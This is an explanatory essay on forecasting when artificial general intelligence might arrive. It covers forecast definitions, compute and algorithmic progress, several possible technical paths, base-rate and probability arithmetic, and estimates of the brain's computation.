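# Short AGI Timelines When the Path Is Uncertain: Algorithmic Progress, Deep Learning and the Priority of Safety Work

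## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and which technique will produce it. Much of the disagreement is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some forecasters expect LLMs, with more computing power and steady refinement, to become AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AGI sooner than most of them do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

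Others think LLMs lack something basic. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build a different sort of system at his startup AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards LLMs as a dead end. Some people who share this view conclude that because AGI needs a new method, it is too far away to worry about. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, accepts the premise for the sake of argument but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow.

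A critic could be entirely right about LLMs and still be wrong about the date. The premise is that something remains to be discovered. To get from that to a date, the critic must also estimate how long the discovery will take and how long it will then take to turn it into a working system. Both could take a long time, but both could also be quick, particularly if the missing method already exists in some neglected research programme.

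### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI above leaves room for argument about "skilled" and "nearly all", and published forecasts use many other definitions. Forecasts on the site Metaculus show how much the definition matters. In 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. Both questions drew large groups on the same site, about 1,800 people for one and 1,900 for the other, so most of the three-year gap presumably comes from the stricter definition of "general" AI.

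The bar for "general" is quite specific. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the criteria in full. A single unified system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when connected to a suitable robot;
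- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A system could do all of this and still be unable to do most professional jobs, and a system that could do every office job would fail if it could not put the car together. The Metaculus date is therefore a forecast of something near AGI in the sense used above, which could arrive before or after AGI itself.

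The AI Futures Project uses the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI for its strongest version of AGI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a somewhat higher bar than matching skilled people. The group separately forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Lifland and his co-authors all think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

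Readers easily confuse the Superhuman AI Researcher with AGI, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. But they doubt that AGI will soon follow, because progress in other fields may have to wait for data that can only come from those fields. They think the two could be many years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

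Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, mentions a February 2026 piece in Nature which argued that the leading systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but calls the matter debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley but have trouble saying at which step they entered it. Ord's own forecasts are for "transformative AI", meaning AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

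### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. For every date *t*, it gives the probability *F*(*t*) that AGI exists by then. In conversation, people rarely give a full distribution. They say they have "a two-year timeline", and *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that this leaves open what the two years refer to. Usually they mean the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The mean is a poor choice because it is infinite or undefined for anyone who allows some chance that AGI never arrives, whether because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban.

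The median doesn't show how the probability is spread on either side of it, which matters a great deal for planning. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval, as of March 2026, ran from three years to a hundred, so he gave about a 10% chance of arrival before the spring of 2029. If a second forecaster also named 2038 but was sure of arrival between 2036 and 2040, a minister who heard only "2038" would treat the two forecasts alike, though only Ord's gives any reason to have emergency plans ready this decade. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord kept his median and still could not rule out arrival within nine months.

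The early tail of a forecast, meaning the probability on the earliest dates, can be large even when the median looks comfortably far off. The Metaculus forecasters' median for "general" AI is November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before the end of March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036.

Quoting only the most likely year, or mode, can mislead in the other direction. In the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that Ord reported in March 2026, the most likely year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he put 10% on the following twelve months and 10% on dates more than 25 years away. (He has since moved his forecast much earlier in the November update, which he co-wrote.) Such distributions are skewed to the right. They rise quickly to a peak and then trail off over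 decades, so the peak comes well before the median.

This has confused journalists. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. When it released a new forecasting model later that year, several newspapers reported that it had postponed its predictions. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objects that the articles compared an old mode with a new median. Part of the reported delay came only from the change of statistic.

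Forecasts also differ in their assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without any slowdown chosen by governments or companies. Someone who expects such a slowdown could agree with all the group's technical judgements and still predict a later date.

### Deep learning, language models and compute

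A neural network is a large calculation that takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer, which does the same. Deep learning means stacking many such layers and using a training procedure to set the weights. The procedure runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. After a vast number of these steps, the network also gives good answers on examples outside its training data.

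An LLM is a deep learning system that developers train in stages. In the first stage, the network learns to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. The less probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger its error. Nearly all LLMs use a network design from 2017 called the transformer, which can draw directly on all earlier tokens when processing each one. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The definition of an LLM includes these later stages, although the popular description of a program that predicts the next word covers only the first stage.

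Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute does not include the computing power later used to run the finished model.

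More training compute generally gives a more capable model, but so do better methods, and forecasters want both on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the usual device, effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency gain over some older reference method. Suppose last year's method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so *A* = 4. If a laboratory trains a model with the new method and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ × 4 = 1.2 × 10²⁶. The model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's method on 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

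The growth of *A* is called algorithmic progress, which means the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI guesses that this compute falls several-fold each year, with very wide error bars. The name is a little misleading because *A*, as researchers usually measure it, rises not only when a laboratory writes a better algorithm but also when it finds or makes better training data.

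The value of *A* in the formula depends on which test defines "the same capability", since a method might be four times as efficient at mathematics and no better at conversation. *A* can also differ between small and large training runs. Some changes of method are scale-dependent improvements, whose efficiency gain grows with training compute, so a fourfold gain in a small experiment could be much larger in a full-sized model.

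Effective compute assumes that the older method could have reached the same result with enough compute. If LLMs would stop short of AGI however much compute they received, the formula breaks down, because no finite value of *A* could express the advantage of a method that got there. Critics of LLMs could also make the weaker claim that LLMs would reach AGI in principle, but only with more compute than anyone could afford to buy.

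### Three possible paths

Astral Codex Ten suggests thinking of AI methods as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, multi-layered ones from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010, transformers from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022 and models that reason at length from 2024. Today's chatbots all share a recent ancestor. If someone expects a "new paradigm", it is useful to ask how far back in the tree they think AGI will branch off.

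The route to AGI may stay on the path of present methods, where AGI comes from LLMs with more computing power, better data and incremental improvements. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he thought the most likely date was 2026 or 2027. He seems to have had something like this path in mind.

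AGI might instead come from new methods within deep learning, meaning neural networks trained in a way as different from LLMs as LLMs were from what preceded them. LeCun, for example, wants to build "world models", which would learn the physical regularities and causal relations of their surroundings, predict the results of actions, and use those predictions to interact with the world. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper, reports that he predicted in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough in AI would come from such systems, not from LLMs. On Astral Codex Ten's reading, he thinks the first AGI may well be a different kind of deep learning system, though he is easily mistaken for a critic of deep learning as a whole.

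The remaining path to AGI is through learning algorithms that differ from deep learning in their basic design. In *Foom and doom 1*, safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects AGI to use an algorithm like the human brain's, which he considers different in kind from an LLM. Such a system could still be a neural network in the broad sense, as the brain is, because that term describes what a system consists of, while "deep learning" also covers how it learns.

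Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. He expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and has long favoured explicit symbols and rules for that role. Whether such a hybrid counts as deep learning depends on which component does most of the learning, and no one can know that before the system exists.

Other boundaries are also unclear. Astral Codex Ten's tree includes the transformer as a landmark invention, but Epoch AI counts the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network for handling text, as ordinary software progress, a rise in *A*. A world model could contain a transformer. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that developers might mix a brain-like algorithm with LLMs, or train it to imitate human data on a far larger scale than any brain does. LLMs good enough to do AI research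 might also find the new method themselves, in which case present methods would have led to AGI without becoming AGI themselves.

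## Base rates and the arithmetic of several possible paths

A forecaster who does not know which of the three paths will lead to AGI can still give a timeline. She estimates how soon AGI would arrive on each path and averages the answers, with more weight on the paths she thinks likelier:

*P*(AGI by *t*) = Σ *P*(path) × *P*(AGI by *t*, given that path)

The symbol Σ means that she adds up the products for all the paths. Statisticians call the result a mixture. A "path" here is the kind of method that produces the first AGI, so only one of them can turn out to be the real one, and the weights must add up to 1. (If she thinks AGI may never arrive, she adds a fourth case in which the chance is zero at every date.)

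Here is an example for 2032. The numbers are illustrative and come from nobody's actual forecast.

| Path | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2032 on this path | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| New methods within deep learning | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| Methods outside deep learning | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.4275 |

The total is about 43%. Suppose she becomes certain that LLMs will never become AGI. She crosses out the first row and scales up the other two weights proportionally, from 0.35 and 0.15 to 0.70 and 0.30. Her chance of AGI by 2032 becomes 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.255, or about 26%, which is a large drop but still far from zero.

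To get her probability of short AGI timelines below 5%, a critic of LLMs would have to show that the other two paths are slow, and the defects of LLMs have little bearing on how fast those paths are.

Scaling up the remaining weights assumes that the failure of LLMs would leave everything else unchanged, which it probably wouldn't. Investors might lose interest in AI, and researchers would have less capable LLMs to help them. The failure would also be some evidence that AGI is harder than she had thought. In addition, her figure of 0.30 was for worlds in which a new deep learning method gets to AGI first, and the first method to succeed tends to be one that succeeds early. The 26% may therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because laboratories would move people and large amounts of compute to the alternatives.

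The table also implies that if AGI arrives by 2032, the probability that present methods produced it is 0.300 / 0.4275, or about 70%. This is higher than their initial weight of 50% because an early arrival is evidence for the fastest path. Safety research aimed at early AGI should therefore mostly apply to LLMs.

The answer changes for later dates. Suppose the same forecaster puts the chances of AGI by 2040 at 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40 for the three paths. Between 2032 and 2040, present methods add 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 to her total probability, new methods within deep learning add about 0.12, and methods outside deep learning add about 0.04. If AGI arrives in those years, the probability that it came from present methods is only about 38%.

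### Yudkowsky's argument against Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, used the same pattern in 2021 to attack Bio Anchors, a well-known 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors estimated the compute needed for AGI from comparisons with biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

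Yudkowsky's reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is an imaginary dialogue with the report's defenders. He grants that AGI might come from deep learning if it comes soon, say in 2025, but then the report's median is decades too late. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, he argues, researchers will have had twenty more years to look for more efficient methods, and AGI will come by "some route that you don't know how to take". He therefore finds it hard to believe the report's central scenario, in which AGI arrives around 2050 from a gigantic version of the methods of 2020.

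He expects a route that needs less computing power because knowledge accumulates and researchers have every incentive to use it. In 2007, thirteen years before Bio Anchors, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a machine learning contest, averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. A modern engineer would train one bigger model, but at the time there was no standard way to turn much more computing power into better results. Someone extrapolating from the methods of 2007 would have estimated the computing power needed for the wrong approach.

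Bio Anchors assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this missed how different new methods can be. By his calculation, that rate implied an improvement of only about fifty times between 2006 and 2021. The techniques of 2006 should then have been able to match any achievement of 2021 with fifty times the compute, which he did not believe.

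Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents point out a gap in his argument. He says the forecast is too late because any better route to AGI would only bring the date forward. That assumes the forecast's own route would work, which he also doubted. If deep learning cannot reach AGI at the predicted compute, and nothing else turns up for a long time, AGI could arrive after 2050. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this. He now holds that the biological method reveals very little about dates, and separately that his own view of AI makes the forecast look too late.

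Five years on, Yudkowsky's conclusion about when AGI will arrive looks better than his view of how it will be built. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible. The dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the later ones come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail. But forecasts moved earlier mostly because deep learning did so well. Yudkowsky had suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up with the training techniques of 2021, would stall at about the level of GPT-4. LLMs have since gone far beyond that level, with extra stages of training. His prediction that something else would replace deep learning by 2040 cannot yet be judged.

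The dialogue also argues that being unsure when AGI will arrive is not in itself a reason to forecast a later date. Many people move their forecasts later when in doubt because a wide spread of dates seems more modest than a narrow one, but probability moved to later dates has to come from earlier ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years from now, and who might reason that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and are probably about halfway there. His distribution is extremely wide, yet it puts about 99% on there being no AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident prediction.

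### How long until the next big advance

That absurd forecast comes from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The same rule gives a much shorter forecast if you start counting from a later date. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied it to the wait for the next big idea in AI.

Suppose the last advance of a certain size came *t* years ago, and the next will come *T* years after that one. Assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between them. Then the fraction of the gap already behind us, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within *s* years if *T* is no more than *t* + *s*, which is the same as saying that *t*/*T* is at least *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of that is

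1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

The probability reaches 25% when *s* = *t*/3, 50% when *s* = *t* and 75% when *s* = 3*t*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of another advance that large is 25% within a little over five years, 50% within 16 and 75% within 48. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should give a 25% chance that the idea will be discovered by the early 2030s.

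The formula would have done fairly well in the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layered network, it would have given a 50% chance of a comparable advance by 1985. The next advance on Alexander's list came in 2010, 34 years later. The formula would have given a 79% chance of one by then, so the wait was long but not astonishing. In 2013, three years into modern deep learning, it would have given a 57% chance of another advance by 2017, when the transformer appeared. But two cases prove little, especially when both come from a list made in hindsight.

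The estimate depends heavily on the choice of milestone. If AGI needs only another idea as big as the reasoning models of 2024, the wait so far is two years and the 25% point is eight months away. If it needs something as fundamental as the neural network itself, which dates from the 1950s, the 25% point is more than twenty years away. The formula doesn't determine which size of advance is required, and that is most of what the two sides disagree about.

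The base rate of big advances also doesn't show whether the next one will be what AGI requires, and AGI might need two. If advances as big as the transformer came at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one would reach 25% after about two and a half years, but the chance of at least two would take nearly nine years to reach 25%. A critic who thinks that LLMs lack several separate things, each as hard to find as the transformer, can accept Alexander's method and still expect AGI much later.

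Alexander himself thinks the formula overestimates the wait. Ideas may get harder to find once the easy ones are taken, but he argues that growing fields usually make up for this by adding researchers, and AI has grown at an unprecedented pace. This effect could be large if the wait is measured in research effort rather than years. If annual effort had doubled every three years since 2017, the total effort since then would double again in less than three years, so the 50% point would fall from nine years to under three. But presumably most of the new researchers work on LLMs. If the missing idea lies elsewhere, far less of that growth would help find it.

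### From discovery to a working system

Alexander's 25% is the chance of discovering a new method, and AGI would come some time after that. The Lindy formula gives the following chances of AGI by 2032 (six years from 2026), assuming that one further advance is enough and that AGI follows it after a fixed lag.

| Lag from discovery to AGI | If AGI needs an advance like the transformer | If AGI needs an advance like deep learning |
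|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 27% |
| 2 years | 31% | 20% |
| 5 years | 10% | 6% |
| 7 years | 0% | 0% |

A five-year lag between the discovery and AGI would cut the chance of AGI by 2032 to a quarter of what it would be with no lag. With a seven-year lag, AGI by 2032 is possible only if someone has already made the discovery. The length of the lag therefore matters at least as much as the date of the discovery.

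Sceptics of short timelines tend to think that even seven years would be remarkably fast, and several precedents support them. Backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how each weight affects the error, dates from about 1970, but deep learning took over image recognition only some forty years later. LeCun published a plan for his own approach in 2022, and two years later he thought it would take at least a decade, and probably much more, to carry out. If LLMs do become AGI, they will have taken at least nine years to get there.

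Byrnes, the advocate of brain-like AGI, draws the opposite lesson from LLMs. In 2018, when they were the subject of a few papers, an expert would have called it wildly unlikely that within seven years companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them, or that they would solve new International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Byrnes takes this only as a sign that seven years is within the normal range for such a change, but that does seem enough to rule out a confident "no".

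Part of the disagreement is about which starting point to measure from. Byrnes accepts that a research programme needs much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to AGI. But the right programme may have begun a decade or more ago without attracting attention. In *Foom and doom 1* he estimates that the new method would take zero to two years to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing humans. He thinks the work remaining once the method looks impressive might be as little as 0 to 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* assumed millions.

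Byrnes's reason is that LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful long before they match people at everything. A brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, so it would look worse than an LLM for most of its development. By the time it could do something LLMs cannot, nearly all the hard problems would already be solved. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that took very little more.

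Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, doubts this in a reply to *Foom and doom 1*. He argues that the first version of any new method will probably be inefficient. He imagines one that needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and he expects removing that inefficiency to take a while. He reads the AlphaZero results as showing that going from skilled human to far superhuman took something like 30 to 300 times more compute. He also points out that a simple idea can take a long time to get working. A 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took years to develop. Greenblatt expects the fast phase to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

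The evidence so far favors Greenblatt's position in this exchange, because every AI method up to now has gone through weak and inefficient versions. His range would still often put AGI within five years of the method's first successes. Neither side supports a lag of several decades after a method begins to work.

Alexander gives a different reason for expecting a short lag. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the computers exist, a laboratory that believed in a new method could give it enough compute almost at once.

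Construction times bear him out on the hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the largest data centres take years to build. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Crusoe's campus in Abilene was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts about two years after construction began. A new method that could run in existing buildings would avoid a wait of roughly that length. This holds only if the method suits the same chips, and if it needs no more compute than the laboratories already have. Otherwise the builders' lead times apply to it as well. (Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would need so little compute that data centres hardly matter.)

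But ChatGPT also required a way to make a text predictor follow instructions. Researchers found one during those five years, and more computers would not have supplied it. Alexander himself lists this step, training on human feedback, as a separate landmark. A new method may also need further discoveries between the first paper and a useful product.

Alexander also predicts that if LLMs stop improving, laboratories will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress will then resume at its old rate. But he argues in the same essay that laboratories will not risk pursuing alternatives while LLMs keep improving. If he is right about that, the alternatives will still be small and untested when laboratories need them, so a few months seems optimistic. A lag of two to five years seems more reasonable for a method that already works on a small scale, and there is a good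 chance it would take longer.

### Multiplying steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a very different calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and get a probability close to zero. They list ten things that must all happen and estimate the probability of each, given the ones before it.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
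| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and builds them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes or advises | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

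The product is 0.4%. Much of the gap between this figure and other forecasts comes from the definition. The paper's "transformative AGI" must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it on a large scale. AGI as defined at the start needs no robots, and it could exist while it was still expensive and scarce. Leaving out the steps for running cost, robots and mass production raises the product to about 9%. A system could also match skilled people without learning faster than they do, and leaving out the faster-learning step as well raises the product to about 23%. The 9% and 23% figures are rough because each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

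AGI has only a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, like the AI Futures Project's, would leave out the regulation step.

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying their separate probabilities instead can give the wrong answer if the steps are linked. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need a little compute or a lot. If it needs a little, three later steps (such as affordable running costs, enough chips and enough electricity) each independently have a 90% chance. If it needs a lot, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

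Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. They consider two objections to their estimate, that it might ignore alternative paths and that the probability of each step might not be estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. They reject the first because their steps do not depend on any particular algorithm, and the second because they did adjust their probabilities. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does.

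The first defence is fair for the step about algorithms, which any of the three paths could satisfy, but weaker for running costs. The paper takes the human brain as its best guide to the compute AGI needs, at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of ten thousand either way. A new method might be attractive because it needs much less compute. If researchers found such a method, algorithms, running costs and chip supply would all stop being obstacles together, which readers can easily miss when each step has a single percentage.

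Small errors in the same direction also build up. Ten steps at 95% each give a combined probability of about 60%, while ten at 85% give about 20%. An estimator who slightly lowers the probability of every step out of caution ends up with a very confident forecast that the outcome won't happen.

Adding up paths can also overstate the chance of AGI. Suppose three approaches each have a 30% chance of reaching AGI by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But suppose instead that each has an independent 60% chance if the world stays calm and none if a war cuts off the supply of chips, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each approach still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now ½ × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%, because the war would block all three. A forecaster can also easily inflate the total by thinking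 up more paths and giving each a few per cent, which is why the weights in a mixture have to add up to 1.

A sensible forecast therefore uses both operations. Conditions that every path needs belong outside the sum, and steps that only one path needs belong inside its own term:

*P*(AGI by *t*) = *P*(no shared obstacle) × Σ *P*(path) × *P*(that path's steps succeed by *t*, given no shared obstacle)

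The forecaster in the first example may have ignored war and regulation. If she now gives them a 20% chance of delaying every path beyond 2032, her estimate falls from 43% to about 34%. If she also rules out LLMs, it falls to about 20%. To bring it near 0.4%, she would need a reason to think each of the other paths will almost certainly take longer than six years.

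## The human brain as evidence that better learning methods exist

Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain proves that learning methods outside deep learning exist. Without evidence for such methods, a forecaster could give them almost no weight. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which it could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. He believes LLMs never will, but doesn't defend that belief in the essay.

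### From the cortex to an undiscovered method

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which he considers the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Much the same structure handles vision, language, movement and reasoning. He concludes that the cortex is a single general learning algorithm that starts from random settings and acquires its abilities through experience.

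The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes for the whole body. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is too many for the genome to specify individually, so it can only encode a procedure for growing and adjusting them.

The procedure must also be very general. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and evolution on the savannah did not select for the ability to design rockets. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, science and computers. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without a redesigned brain. Byrnes expects AGI to learn new jobs in the same way, without a separate research project for each one.

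Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory could be run as a program that would do everything the cortex does. No such program exists, so there must be a powerful learning method that nobody has discovered.

This last step is the weakest. AI researchers could have stumbled on something close to the brain's algorithm even if neuroscientists haven't identified it. One commenter on the essay quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also points out that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which might mean that scale matters more than the details of the algorithm. Another commenter,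 who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing. On this view, LLMs lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, and AGI will be an LLM with some extra parts.

If either commenter is right, the brain is still evidence that better methods than today's are possible, but those methods could be a form of deep learning. A forecaster who accepts Byrnes's facts about the brain should therefore split the resulting confidence between improved deep learning and methods outside it.

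### How much computation the brain does

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. Training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022. He uses GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the reference, so this is about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

He gives his reasons in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It builds on a long report for Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer:

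- count the signals passing between neurons and estimate the arithmetic needed to model each one;
- take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scale up;
- use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate an upper limit;
- work from the amount of communication within the brain, a method he discusses only briefly.

Carlsmith gives most weight to estimating the brain's computation by counting the signals that cross its synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%.

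Byrnes prefers the low end at each step and arrives at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. He then argues that even this is too high, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood the algorithm could write it directly for the chip. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes thinks writing the algorithm directly might cut the requirement by a factor of 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. He settles on 10¹⁴ as a cautious upper bound.

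Other forecasters have used far higher figures. The last column of this table shows how many Nvidia RTX 4090s, the gaming card Byrnes has in mind, would be needed to reach each figure, at 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second per card.

| Estimate for human-level AI | FLOP per second | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Metaculus median in 2023, five years after the first such AI | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |
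| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, central range | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 1.2 to 12 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least a million, and much of the pessimism about running costs in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* comes from the estimate in the bottom row. None of the estimates is a measurement. Carlsmith calls his own figures "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

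A computer needs enough memory as well as enough operations per second. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised some 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system near the new limit would not fit on one. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, told Byrnes that training would take more like 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes lowered his confidence a little in response. He published a 75% chance that one card could run a human-level system, and he stood by that figure in 2024.

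A child takes about twenty years, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, to become a competent adult. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, that much training would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of GPT-4's training compute. At 10²¹, it would take 30,000 times GPT-4's. Byrnes's lower figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP would still take a single RTX 4090 more than seven years, although he guesses "many months". The difference hardly matters to his argument, since he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that are each more than ten times as fast. At full speed, they would finish in about three weeks.

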